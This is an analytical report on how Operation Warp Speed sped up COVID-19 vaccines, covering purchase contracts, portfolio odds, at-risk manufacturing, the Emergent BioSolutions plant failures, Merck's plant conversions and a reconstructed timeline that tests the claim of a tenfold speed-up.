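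The $300 million bonus gave Moderna no reason to finish before 31 January, and it was less than the value of getting vaccines two hours earlier. That comparison is based on an estimate by Ahuja and colleagues that getting vaccines three months earlier was worth about $390 billion to the United States, or more than $4 billion a day.

They still advise against speed bonuses large enough to match that value. A company can't control how quickly trial volunteers become infected or whether an adverse event pauses the trial, so a huge bonus would expose it to too much risk. Installing capacity is more predictable, which is one reason they recommend that governments pay for it directly.

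### Options and termination

The contract also gave the government four options, each for another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. An option gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price.

Options to buy more doses protected the government from a hold-up problem of its own. Without them, if only one or two vaccines had worked, their makers could have charged far more for the next order. The government exercised its first Moderna option on 11 December 2020, a week before the FDA authorized the vaccine. Even then, it did not have to take an unauthorized vaccine, because delivery depended on the FDA's permission, according to Moderna's *Total of 200 million doses ordered by the U.S government to date*.

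By June 2021 the government had ordered all 500 million doses. A contract modification by the U.S. Army Contracting Command raised the total to about $8.15 billion, almost exactly what the original price list implied. Pfizer's price rose more. The amounts Bown lists come to about $24 a dose for the 200 million doses ordered in July 2021, up from $19.50 a year earlier.

Termination terms limited the government's losses if a vaccine failed. The government could end AstraZeneca's agreement if the FDA put the trials on hold for long enough, and Moderna's if the vaccine wasn't authorized. It could also order Moderna to stop work for up to 30 days, rather than the usual 90, while officials decided what to do. If Moderna kept working despite the order, it couldn't claim extra payment.

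These rights could have recreated the hold-up problem if the government had used them to escape deals it no longer liked. Bown finds no sign that it did. The government appears to have kept its 2020 commitments to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, even though none of their vaccines had U.S. authorization by the end of 2021. That should make a similar promise more credible next time.

### Signing the contracts quickly

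Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets detailed rules on matters such as accounting and intellectual property. An agency with authorization from Congress can instead sign an "other transaction agreement" and negotiate most of the terms from scratch. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting*, a July 2021 audit, counts seven such agreements for vaccines, worth $8.9 billion. Of the six production awards, only Moderna's was an ordinary contract.

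For the six agreements that began with a pandemic solicitation, the median time from solicitation to award was 54 days. In an earlier GAO review, ordinary weapons contracts took a median of about nine months. But a sample of earlier Defense Department agreements of the same flexible type took nearly ten months, so the type of agreement can't explain most of the difference. The Army also signed an ordinary contract with Moderna only about a month after the company's proposal.

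The Army also saved time by adding vaccine projects for Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi to an existing agreement with a medical research consortium, whose standard terms dated from 2016. Emergency legislation saved more time by letting lower-ranking officials approve the largest deals and letting the department notify Congress afterwards. HHS didn't have enough contracting staff, so the Army did much of the work.

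Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca started work before their agreements with the government were complete. The companies and the government did not settle some important terms, including the total cost and parts of the clinical trials, until December 2020. The Defense Department bought Pfizer's first 100 million doses under its authority to buy prototypes, so the purchase legally counted as a prototype project. Pfizer had not finished delivering those doses when officials wanted more that December and switched to an ordinary contract.

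### If a company stopped production or faced lawsuits

Because paying a company didn't guarantee that it would keep making its vaccine, five of the six production awards included a clause for third-party manufacture. If a company couldn't supply enough doses and chose to stop production, or went bankrupt, it had to license its formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could make the vaccine for the government.

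The clause didn't apply if a company had quality problems but kept trying, if it raised its price for later orders, or if the government wanted more doses than the company could make. Defense officials also told GAO that another manufacturer would need suitable plants and expertise, and that buying a different vaccine might be quicker. They couldn't get the clause into Pfizer's agreement because the government had not helped develop Pfizer's vaccine.

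The companies also had protection from lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 lets the health secretary shield those who make, distribute or administer emergency medical products from injury claims, and Azar issued a declaration for Covid-19 in March 2020. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Other injured people can apply to a federal compensation program. Without the shield, companies would presumably have wanted a higher price to cover possible claims from millions of healthy people, a cost they could hardly estimate from a few months of trial data.

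### Why the government backed six candidates

The chance that at least one vaccine works depends on how many candidates there are and on whether they are likely to fail together. In the August 2020 version of their model, Ahuja and colleagues assume that a candidate succeeds only if four things go right:

- A vaccine against the virus is possible at all (90%).
- The platform works (60% for messenger RNA, 80% for carrier-virus and protein vaccines).
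- The particular variety of that platform works (80%).
- The candidate itself works and reaches large-scale production (50% if it is already in Phase 3).

Multiplying these gives a Phase 3 candidate a 21.6% chance if it uses messenger RNA and 28.8% if it uses one of the other two platforms. Suppose that all six of the government's candidates were in Phase 3. If their results were independent, the chance that all six would fail is

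0.784² × 0.712⁴ ≈ 0.16

and the chance of at least one success is about 84%.

In the model, though, the candidates share risks. If messenger RNA doesn't work as a platform, Pfizer and Moderna fail together. Assume that the two candidates on each platform are also of the same variety. If a vaccine is possible at all, the chance that at least one of the messenger RNA pair works is 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.36. For each of the other pairs it is 0.48. The chance of at least one success among the six is then

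0.9 × (1 − 0.64 × 0.52 × 0.52) ≈ 0.74

or ten percentage points less than before. Six carrier-virus vaccines of the same variety would have had only a 57% chance, which is why it made sense to choose three platforms.

Assuming that all six candidates were in Phase 3 overstates the odds. Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi were at earlier stages in August 2020, and using the model's lower odds for those stages reduces the chance of at least one success to about 65%. By this estimate, the government faced roughly a one-in-three risk that all six would fail.

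The FDA had authorized three of the six vaccines by the end of 2021. Ahuja and colleagues concede that the world may have been lucky or the odds they estimated may have been too low.

### The case for backing 27

Under the same model, the recommended investment for the United States was 27 candidates, with enough capacity to make 462 million courses a month. Most candidates were expected to fail, leaving capacity for only about 98 million a month. At $10 for each course of annual capacity, the full investment would cost about $55 billion. Bown compares this with the $18 billion in contracts for the six candidates in 2020 and concludes that the government should have spent more than three times as much. The contracts also covered trials and finished doses, so the gap in spending on capacity alone was probably wider.

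The model's six top-ranked candidates, which were not the six the government chose, give a 74% chance of getting at least one vaccine. Expanding to the top 27 raises that chance only to 88%. A larger portfolio helps mainly by providing more doses in the first months, when each dose is most valuable.

The recommendation assumes that early investment makes vaccines available three months sooner. Ahuja and colleagues also tried other assumptions:

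| Assumptions for the United States | Candidates | Capacity cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: three months saved, $10 per course of annual capacity | 27 | $170 |
| Six months saved | 30 | $175 |
| Each candidate half as likely to fail for reasons of its own | 25 | $124 |
| Capacity costs $20 | 18 | $223 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | $275 |

The best number of candidates therefore depends heavily on the cost of capacity. The case for spending more depends less on that cost, because the 2020 contracts came to about $55 per person, less than half the lowest figure in the table. Even so, half the recommended budget would have bought about 84% of the expected benefits for the United States.

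To value the shortfall, Ahuja and colleagues compared the capacity under contract with the capacity they recommended, based on their model, at a price of $20. They estimate that the larger investment would have let the country finish vaccinating 70% of its people in March 2021 instead of July, with an extra benefit of $167 billion. This estimate is generous in assuming that people would have taken doses as fast as plants could make them. But they also assumed that treatments and other measures would have halved the harm from the virus by the time vaccines arrived, which proved too optimistic and made the estimated benefit smaller.

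Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) reports that its author's group advised rich countries to invest $100 billion or more in total and met "sticker shock" everywhere.

The most doubtful assumption is that the United States could have bought this much capacity without driving up the price. Many experts in 2020 thought there were hard limits on how fast production could grow, and the shortages of filters and bioreactor bags suggest that they were partly right. If supply responds only weakly to price, the world price of capacity in the model is about $40, and the United States would back 12 candidates instead of 27. Ahuja and colleagues reply that actual capacity at the end of 2020 was higher than early forecasts, so supply could expand somewhat. They also recommend that governments stockpile inputs, or pay for spare capacity to make them, before the next pandemic, so that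 money spent in the emergency buys more production.

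## How factories were prepared and run before trial results

After a contract was signed, someone had to choose a plant, equip it, staff it and show that it could make the vaccine consistently. In 2020 the developers did this work while their trials were running. Pfizer and Moderna had doses ready to ship when the FDA authorized their vaccines. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also worked, but its main American plant wasn't ready, and the company had only about 3.9 million doses when its vaccine was authorized, according to Fortune (2021).

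### What overlapped

Getting a plant ready to make a new vaccine takes roughly six steps.

1. Site selection. The developer looks for a plant with suitable space, which usually makes something else already.
2. Technology transfer. The developer hands over its recipe and test methods and teaches the plant's staff to use them.
3. Equipment. The plant orders and installs bioreactors (the tanks in which cells grow), filters and filling lines.
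4. Hiring. The plant recruits and trains operators, managers and quality-control staff.
5. Validation. The plant makes batches to show that the process gives the same product every time.
6. Production. The plant makes doses for sale.

In any vaccine program, the company has to make some batches during development because the FDA reviews the manufacturing process before it licenses a vaccine, as GAO notes. The new step in 2020 was building capacity for hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew the Phase 3 results.

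With invented numbers, the two ways of ordering the work look like this:

```
One after the other
  trials (8 months) -> prepare plant (6) -> make doses (2)
  first doses after 16 months

At the same time
  trials (8 months)
  prepare plant (6) -> make doses (2)
  first doses after 8 months
```

Running the trials and the factory work at the same time saves as many months as the shorter of the two takes. If the factory work took 12 months instead of eight, the overlap would still save eight months, but the doses would arrive four months after the eight-month trials ended.

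Building the plant and making doses before the trial results wastes money if the vaccine fails. Suppose the plant and first doses cost $500 million and the vaccine has a 30% chance of success. A company that starts early has a 70% chance of losing up to $500 million, for an average loss of up to $350 million. Waiting for the results would avoid this loss.

That expected loss is large for a company but not for a country in a pandemic. Ahuja and colleagues' estimate implies that earlier vaccination was worth more than $4 billion a day to the United States, so a 30% chance of gaining one day is worth about $1.2 billion. The estimate covers the whole national supply, so a plant that provided a tenth of it would have to save about three days to justify the expected loss.

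The federal government funded manufacturing for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson before it funded their Phase 3 trials. Moderna received $53 million to expand its manufacturing capacity in May 2020, two months before the government funded its Phase 3 trial, according to the list of contracts in Bown. Johnson & Johnson received its production award in August and $454 million for its Phase 3 trial in November. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although the FDA had authorized only two of the vaccines. The sixth, Sanofi, delayed large-scale production because of its early trial results. Companies therefore took the risk that their vaccines would fail in Phase 3, but they could still hold back production if earlier data looked bad.

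### Three ways to get a plant

Experts told GAO that most vaccine manufacturing capacity was already in use before the pandemic. Developers had to take space from other products or add new capacity, and they did it in three ways.

Pfizer cleared space in its own plants and used its existing staff. It told GAO that it had generally been able to hire the other specialists it needed. Moderna hired Lonza and Catalent, and later a third contractor, Baxter, to fill more vials.

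The third way was to use government-supported centers that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) had set up in 2012 to keep manufacturing capacity in reserve for an emergency. One was at Emergent BioSolutions, whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make drug substance for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Another, run by Texas A&M University and the contract manufacturer Fujifilm Diosynth, was to make Novavax's vaccine.

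| Route | Developers | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Own plants | Pfizer | About 600 million doses from US plants by the end of 2021 |
| Contract manufacturers | Moderna | About 300 million doses from US plants by the end of 2021 |
| Government-backed reserve sites | Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca, Novavax | No doses for the American public by the end of March 2021 |

Pfizer, which used its own factories, and Moderna, which hired contractors, had supplied similar amounts of vaccine by the end of February 2021, so hiring contractors was about as fast at first. Pfizer later supplied more. It added a filling line in Michigan and began using a plant in Kansas, while Moderna hired three more American contractors. Pfizer was also a much larger company with a different vaccine, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of plants alone.

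The reserve sites should have had a head start, because the government had been paying for them for years. Emergent had a fair test in 2021 and failed. The Texas site wasn't fairly tested, since the FDA didn't authorize Novavax's vaccine that year.

### Engineers, visas and officials in the plants

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers assessed one manufacturer's plant and oversaw the construction of two more production suites there. It also oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, some with makers of glass vials and of cell culture media, the nutrients cells need to grow. Defense officials told GAO that where companies were upgrading fill-finish plants, the Corps provided an extra check on the contractors' work and used its contacts with state and local governments to help with permits.

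Some equipment and some of the people who knew how to install it came from abroad. Military planes could bring machines from Europe in hours, and Customs and Border Protection sped equipment through the ports. But a bioreactor can't be used until someone has tested and certified it, so the State Department also sped up visas for foreign technicians and engineers.

The Defense Department also assigned 16 people to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own staff. Officials extended the assignment at Emergent from mid-February to mid-April 2021 because the company was still recruiting.

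The government also placed its own supply chain managers at manufacturing sites, and in the fall of 2020 they reported progress to the program's leaders every day. Each developer had a federal coordination team that met with it daily that fall to discuss what it needed and what might go wrong. BARDA helped one company find an additional manufacturer. But representatives of two companies told GAO, for a January 2022 audit, that they had to give the same information to several agencies and at first weren't sure who in the government made the decisions.

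Nobody has estimated how many days this help saved, and most of the evidence comes from officials describing their own work. Pfizer, a large company with its own factories, kept officials out of its plants and still received the first authorization, so it evidently didn't need them there. Moderna, which had little manufacturing experience, may have needed them.

The program's own schedule doesn't show which step held up which vaccine either. From June 2020 officials kept a master schedule of hundreds of tasks, from clinical trials to shipping. When GAO examined a May 2021 version, it could not identify a valid critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's total duration. Some tasks also lacked links to the later tasks that depended on them, so officials couldn't rely on the schedule to show how one late delivery would affect the final date. The daily meetings may have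 made up for this at the time, but they don't help anyone trying to trace the delays now.

### Vials, bags and filters

Even a plant prepared early can't start a batch until all its inputs arrive, so the slowest delivery determines the start date. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. They had trouble getting disposable reactor bags, reagents and certain chemicals.

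The government signed contracts that paid makers of glass tubing, vials, syringes and needles to expand. Bown points out that these products are fairly standard, so officials could subsidize them without knowing much about how any particular vaccine was made. They could also be confident the money would be useful whichever vaccine succeeded.

Specialized inputs were harder to secure. BARDA's experts worked with all six developers to list the critical supplies they had in common, and officials identified Cytiva as the main supplier to many of the developers. Cytiva's $32 million contract came only two months before the first authorization, which was late for a new production line to affect the first doses. In April 2021 the government awarded $13 million to Meissner, a filter maker. The two awards together equal about 0.25% of the $18 billion in 2020 contracts with the vaccine developers.

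Suppliers were also spending their own money to expand, so the low figure doesn't prove that the government underspent. But a few million dollars for filters might have done more in early 2021 than the same sum spent on another vaccine plant that needed them.

Supply chains could also break in places officials hadn't chosen to strengthen. A fire at one American facility delayed deliveries of a raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign facility forced production of the material to move to another country. Officials told GAO they expected the vaccine companies' existing stocks to cover the gap.

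### How Emergent lost 525 million doses

The fullest account of the Baltimore plant is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. It is strongly critical of the Trump administration, but it draws on company emails, inspection findings and dose counts from the vaccine developers.

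The government knew about the plant's problems when it awarded Emergent $628 million on 24 May 2020 to support production and reserve capacity. On 1 April BARDA had found "substantial evidence" that the site was not following good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum standards for making drugs. That month FDA inspectors also found that employees lacked training for their particular jobs and that the plant did too little to keep products separate. Robert Kadlec, who led the HHS preparedness office at the time, later told investigators that he hadn't heard about the adverse findings before the award, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

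In June the FDA told Emergent that it didn't consider the plant ready for commercial production. The company started making AstraZeneca's vaccine commercially in late July, before it had fixed all the deficiencies. In reports to HHS that summer, it said most of its temporary employees had "little or no pharmaceutical experience".

The losses began in October and November, when Emergent abandoned or rejected seven AstraZeneca batches because of microbial contamination. In December, contamination and equipment failure led to the loss of about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson tested a batch of its vaccine that Emergent had made in February and found it contaminated with AstraZeneca's vaccine. The borrowed defense staff were working in quality control at the plant during this period, so extra people alone were not enough to prevent the contamination.

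The Biden administration ended AstraZeneca production at the plant on 11 April and paused Johnson & Johnson's five days later. Emergent restarted production on 11 August, just under four months after the pause began.

| What happened to the doses | Johnson & Johnson | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the pause and lost to quality failures | 195 million | 46 million |
| Made before the pause and expired in quarantine | – | 60 million |
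| Made after the restart and lost by February 2022 | 90 million | – |
| Made after the restart and condemned in August 2022 | 135 million | – |
| Total | 420 million | 106 million |

The exact total is 525.2 million. Bown's figure of about 300 million covers only the first two rows. The counts include batches that Emergent abandoned partway through, so many of these doses never became finished vaccine. The FDA eventually released about 180 million doses that the plant had made before the pause.

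Haste explains part of the failure. Johnson & Johnson executives decided to go ahead in November 2020 even though their compliance director had pointed out the risks. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines, told congressional staff that the agency had been somewhat lenient with Emergent. In ordinary times the plant would probably have had to fix its problems first.

But Emergent's quality problems began before the pandemic and continued after the rush. A senior manager at the company wrote in June 2020 about having warned its leaders about its quality systems "for a few years". The plant restarted after four months of repairs and made 15 batches for Johnson & Johnson, but lost all of them. The company said in Medical Xpress' *J&J COVID vaccine factory forced to trash even more doses* (2022) that no doses made there since the restart had reached the market.

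Four-fifths of the doses lost at Emergent were of a vaccine that worked and that the FDA authorized. At-risk manufacturing means accepting that money may be wasted on a vaccine that doesn't work, but officials had underestimated the danger of faulty production. Quality checks caught the contaminated batch before it went into vials, according to Johnson & Johnson.

The lost material was cheap. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay Emergent $2.5 million per batch of roughly 15 million doses in the first year, or about 17 cents a dose. The government separately paid Emergent $330 million before ending its contract in November 2021. The delay mattered more than the lost material because officials wanted enough vaccine for 265 million adults by the end of May 2021, and the Pfizer and Moderna doses due by then would cover only 200 million. Johnson & Johnson was supposed to cover the rest with 87 million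 doses of its one-dose vaccine. Emergent's failure slowed the campaign but did not stop it, because the government had backed several vaccines.

Emergent's experience is a warning about any standby capacity, including computing equipment held for an AI restart. The government had kept a building and equipment in reserve for eight years, but not a workforce with recent practice in running them at commercial scale. It discovered how much that mattered only when it needed the vaccine.

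### Merck's two conversions

By March 2021 Johnson & Johnson had an authorized vaccine but too few doses. Its rival Merck had experienced staff and factories, and its own vaccine candidates had failed, so the Biden administration brought the two companies together. Merck would convert a plant in West Point, Pennsylvania, for fill-finish and another in Durham, North Carolina, to make the drug substance. According to Merck, BARDA would contribute up to $268.8 million to adapt existing plants. The government used the Defense Production Act to give the work priority.

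The *Washington Post* reported at the time that the fill-finish plant might take up to two months to get ready, according to Fortune. It took seven months, and the first doses came out in late 2021. They went mainly to other countries, which by then needed them more.

The Durham plant produced nothing in 2021. That October, the companies still expected it to start commercial production, and Johnson & Johnson hoped for regulatory clearance in the second quarter of 2022. The plant had still made no commercial doses when Fox Business published *J&J slashes production of its unpopular COVID-19 shot*, after the two companies entered arbitration in October 2022.

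An unnamed person familiar with the project blamed technical problems at the plant and late ingredients and components, and said some parts were late because the government had stopped giving Johnson & Johnson's orders priority. The priority ratings that officials removed in June 2021 belonged to other developers, so this claim, if right, must refer to a different decision. Falling demand probably mattered too. Americans had received only about 19 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by then, compared with roughly 400 million of Pfizer's original shot, and there was less and less reason to finish a difficult conversion.

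Merck's experience is the program's best evidence of how fast a company can convert a plant once it knows that a vaccine works. Merck had existing buildings, long experience with vaccines, federal money and priority for supplies, but it still took seven months to prepare for the simpler of the two manufacturing stages, though it might have moved faster with more urgency. If Pfizer and Moderna had waited for their December 2020 authorizations before preparing their plants, then at Merck's pace they would have filled their first commercial vials in July 2021.

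## How long each step took and how typical that speed was

The first Americans outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine 339 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Operation Warp Speed existed for the last 213 of those days. Using the program as a benchmark requires knowing which steps determined the total time and which of those steps the program could speed up.

### From the sequence to mid-2021

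The contract and rating dates below come from Bown, and the trial dates from company announcements. The last column marks the critical path to the first injection, which used Pfizer's vaccine.

| Date | Event | Days from sequence | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence | 0 | Yes |
| 11 February | HHS funds Johnson & Johnson's early vaccine work | 32 | |
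| 16 March | Moderna starts the first US trial | 66 | |
| 16 April | HHS awards Moderna $430 million for development | 97 | |
| 23 April | Pfizer and BioNTech start their first trial, in Germany | 104 | Yes |
| 15 May | The government announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 | |
| 6 July | Novavax gets its production contract | 178 | |
| 21 July | The government orders 100 million Pfizer doses | 193 | |
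| 27 July | Pfizer and Moderna start large-scale efficacy trials | 199 | Yes |
| 5 August | Johnson & Johnson gets its production contract | 208 | |
| 11 August | Moderna gets its production contract | 214 | |
| 8 September | Moderna gets a priority rating | 242 | |
| 10 September | Novavax gets a priority rating | 244 | |
| 21 September | Johnson & Johnson gets a priority rating | 255 | |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first efficacy result | 304 | Yes |
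| 20 November | Pfizer applies for emergency use authorization | 315 | Yes |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 336 | Yes |
| 14 December | First injections outside a trial | 339 | Yes |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 343 | |
| 22 December | Pfizer gets a priority rating | 347 | |
| 31 January 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses | 387 | |
| 27 February | The FDA authorizes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 414 | |
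| 29 March | Companies have released 226 million doses | 444 | |
| May | The European Union's total output passes that of the United States | – | |
| June | India's total output passes that of the United States | – | |

These dates give the following intervals:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence | Program announced | 126 |
| Program announced | First injections | 213 |
| Program announced | 63.7 million doses released | 261 |
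| Moderna's production contract | Moderna's authorization | 129 |
| Pfizer's first order | Pfizer's authorization | 143 |
| Johnson & Johnson's production contract | Johnson & Johnson's authorization | 206 |
| Moderna's production contract | Moderna's priority rating | 28 |
| Johnson & Johnson's production contract | Johnson & Johnson's priority rating | 47 |
| Novavax's production contract | Novavax's priority rating | 66 |
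| Pfizer's first order | Pfizer's priority rating | 154 |

Moderna's 129 days from signed contract to finished product understate the time it needed, because it had been expanding its manufacturing with federal money since 24 May, 208 days before the authorization. Its factories were ready in time because that work began early. The work was probably not unusually fast, since Merck later took about as long, seven months, to convert a plant for fill-finish.

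The delays before the ratings are harder to excuse. An executive order in March 2020 had already given HHS the power to set priorities for medical supplies, so officials didn't have to wait for legal authority. By October they had evidently learned to award a contract and rate it at the same time, since AstraZeneca's contract of 28 October carried a rating from the start. Moderna received its rating 101 days before its authorization, while its trial still had months to run. The four-week wait for that rating probably didn't delay Moderna's first doses, but it may have reduced the number that were ready.

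### The critical path to the first dose

GAO found that the program's schedule had no valid critical path, but the dates are enough to reconstruct one for the first injection. Pfizer already had doses ready to ship in December 2020, so manufacturing was not holding up the first injection.

| Step for Pfizer's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Sequence to first trial | 104 |
| First trial to start of large-scale efficacy trial | 95 |
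| Start of that trial to first efficacy result | 105 |
| First efficacy result to application | 11 |
| Application to authorization | 21 |
| Authorization to first injection | 3 |
| Total | 339 |

Testing in people, from the first trial to the application, took 211 days, or 62% of the total. Much of that time was spent waiting for the vaccine's biological effects. Participants got their second dose of Pfizer's vaccine 21 days after the first, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, so a participant reached that mark about 81 days after joining. Pfizer applied 116 days after its large trial began, which left about 35 days to enroll the first half of the volunteers and compile the data.

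The safety requirement also explains why Pfizer didn't apply on the day it announced that its vaccine worked well. Too few participants had been observed for long enough.

More money could have paid for more trial sites and perhaps shortened the 35 days, but it couldn't have shortened the 81 days unless the FDA had accepted less evidence. An earlier rating or a larger factory wouldn't have made the first injection happen sooner.

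### From the first dose to 300 million

After authorization, the supply of doses depended on the plants' output. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, 21% of HHS's June goal. They were also behind a later, easier schedule. According to GAO, the companies with authorized vaccines had contracts to provide 200 million doses by 31 March and had released 32% of them with two months left.

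Companies tripled their average weekly releases, from 8 million doses between December and mid-February to 24 million between 22 February and 29 March, according to GAO's April 2021 audit. At the second rate, they would have passed 300 million around 20 April. Bown counts deliveries instead and puts the total at more than 250 million at the end of April, which would mean the 300-millionth dose came in May. By either count, the 300 million doses took 11 to 12½ months from the program's announcement, compared with seven for the first dose, and arrived three or four months late.

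By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million of them. Some of the difference was a reporting lag, because providers had 72 hours to record each injection. In February bad weather delayed about 6 million doses, or three days' supply. State and local officials told GAO that they often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when, and some had to hire and train vaccination staff while still running the rest of their Covid-19 response.

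Distribution limited vaccinations in the first weeks, but the supply of doses largely determined the pace until spring. The purchase contracts, priority ratings and early factory work mainly affected the time between the first dose and the 300-millionth.

### What existed before May 2020

When the government announced the program in May, 126 of the 339 days had passed. Bown's list of contracts includes about $956 million that HHS had awarded to Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi, Merck and Moderna by 16 April. The program deserves credit for that money only if "Operation Warp Speed" means all federal support for the vaccines, rather than just the organization announced in May.

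The scientific head start was much longer. Researchers working on MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, had found a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. They could apply the same change to the new virus almost at once. Moderna developed its vaccine with scientists at the National Institutes of Health. In October 2013, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had awarded the company a grant of up to $24.6 million for its messenger RNA platform. Johnson & Johnson used a platform from its Ebola vaccine.

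This earlier work also shortened the testing. All six companies told GAO that experience with their platforms helped them through steps they would normally have to complete for each new vaccine. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies on the same platform and decided it didn't need a separate one for Covid-19. At least half of the companies started their first human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They used data from older vaccines instead, or did those studies at the same time as the trials.

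Companies also spent less time between trial phases. One told GAO that reviewing Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3 might normally take six months, but took three weeks for Covid-19.

Some of these shortcuts had drawbacks. Another company didn't take the time to find the smallest dose that would work. It chose one that was likely to be effective and that people could tolerate, accepting that it might be higher than necessary. If it was, each batch of drug substance vaccinated fewer people than it could have, so saving time in the trials may have reduced supply in early 2021.

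The epidemic itself made the trials faster. Researchers learn whether a vaccine works by comparing how many people fall ill in the vaccine and placebo groups, so they have to wait for enough cases. Pfizer's final analysis had 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the efficacy was roughly

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group, and the waiting time is approximately

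months = cases needed ÷ (people in the placebo group × share who fall ill each month)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people in its placebo group. If 0.4% of them fall ill each month, the trial gets 80 cases a month and takes two months. If the rate is 0.1%, it takes eight months. The organizers could offset the lower rate by enrolling four times as many volunteers, but they would have to find, inject and monitor them all.

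Rising infections across the United States in the autumn of 2020 sped up the vaccine trials. A program with the same budget and managers would have taken longer to test a vaccine against a rarer disease.

### Pfizer as a partial comparison

Unlike Moderna, Pfizer reached authorization without federal development money or a priority rating. The two companies started their large trials on the same day, and the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's.

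Even Moderna's extra week may have come from its dosing schedule rather than from management or money. Its participants waited 28 days between doses, compared with 21 for Pfizer's, so Moderna needed seven more days to collect the same length of safety data after the second dose. Apart from that, the two companies were about equally fast.

Pfizer is an imperfect control, so its timeline doesn't show that federal development money and ratings made no difference to the date of authorization. Federal support might have allowed Moderna, a start-up, to keep up with a much larger company that didn't need it. BioNTech's European funding also means that Pfizer's vaccine was not a purely private project.

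Pfizer also had a federal order, which made it less risky to spend its own money. But the order came too late to explain the whole schedule. Pfizer had announced in May that it would clear space in its factories, and it signed the deal only six days before its large trial began. It may have expected, correctly, that governments would buy a working vaccine on good terms.

Johnson & Johnson was the first of the six companies to get federal money for its Covid-19 vaccine, in February 2020, and the last of the three to get an authorization. Like Pfizer's experience, this suggests that funding dates are a poor guide to finishing dates when the vaccines and trials differ so much.

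The comparison is enough to show that a vaccine could have arrived in December 2020 without the program's full package of support, but we can't infer from it what Pfizer would have done without any American order.

### How much of the speed the program caused

Nobody can rerun 2020 without Operation Warp Speed, but it is possible to look at each source of speed separately.

| What saved time | Approximate saving | Main cause |
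|---|---|---|
| Data from earlier vaccines on the same platforms | Unmeasured | Research before 2020 |
| Faster move from Phase 2 to Phase 3 | About five months at one company | Company decisions, with the FDA's agreement |
| Emergency authorization before a full license | Up to eight months | A 2004 law and the FDA's decision to use it |
| High infection rates | Probably months | The epidemic |
| Preparing plants during trials | About seven months at Merck's later pace | Federal funding for Moderna, mostly Pfizer's own money for Pfizer |

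The time savings overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, if the trials had taken seven months longer, preparing the factories early would have saved the same amount of time on that step, but the plants would have sat idle until the trials ended.

The estimate of the time saved by emergency authorization comes from Pfizer's vaccine, which the FDA licensed on 23 August 2021, 255 days after authorizing it. A license application typically includes at least six months of safety follow-up, compared with a median of two months for the emergency authorizations. The FDA and Pfizer might have moved faster if the vaccine had been unavailable until it was licensed, so the saving of about eight months is an upper estimate. It is still at least as large as the saving from any of the program's own mechanisms.

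Preparing plants early is the time saving most plausibly due to the program, especially for Moderna. If Moderna had waited for authorization before preparing its factories, it would not yet have made any of the 55 million doses it had supplied by the end of February 2021. The country would have had only Pfizer's 48 million doses, less than half the actual supply, during a winter when thousands of people were dying every day.

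This calculation may give the program too much credit, because Moderna could have raised some of the money from investors. It may also give too little, because it assumes that Pfizer would have made just as many doses for Americans without a federal order. On balance, the program probably changed the date of the first injection by a few weeks at most, but it roughly doubled the number of doses available in the first two and a half months, which was worth a great deal.

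### The claim of a tenfold speed-up

Advocates of repeating the program, including IFP, often point out that it produced a vaccine ten times faster than normal. This comparison usually relies on the rule of thumb that a new vaccine takes about ten years.

The arithmetic is right for one pair of dates. Pfizer's authorization came 11 months after the genetic sequence, and 120 months divided by 11 is 10.9. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

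| Start | Finish | Duration | Speed relative to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence | Pfizer's emergency authorization | 11 months | 10.9 times |
| Genetic sequence | Pfizer's license | 19 months | 6.2 times |
| DARPA's grant to Moderna | Moderna's emergency authorization | 86 months | 1.4 times |

The first row compares different parts of vaccine development. The ten years cover roughly the whole path from early research to a license, while the 11 months leave out years of research on the platforms and on coronaviruses and end with an emergency authorization. Counting from DARPA's grant overstates the time, since in 2013 nobody was working on a vaccine for a still-unknown virus. The fair figure lies somewhere between the first and last rows.

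The ten-year norm is also an average of projects that mostly weren't urgent. Companies pause between phases to raise money, negotiate with regulators, or decide whether the market justifies continuing. Before Covid-19, the usual example of fast vaccine development was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. The 11 months for the Covid-19 vaccines was between four and five times as fast. GAO says their development was considerably faster than any earlier vaccine development in the United States.

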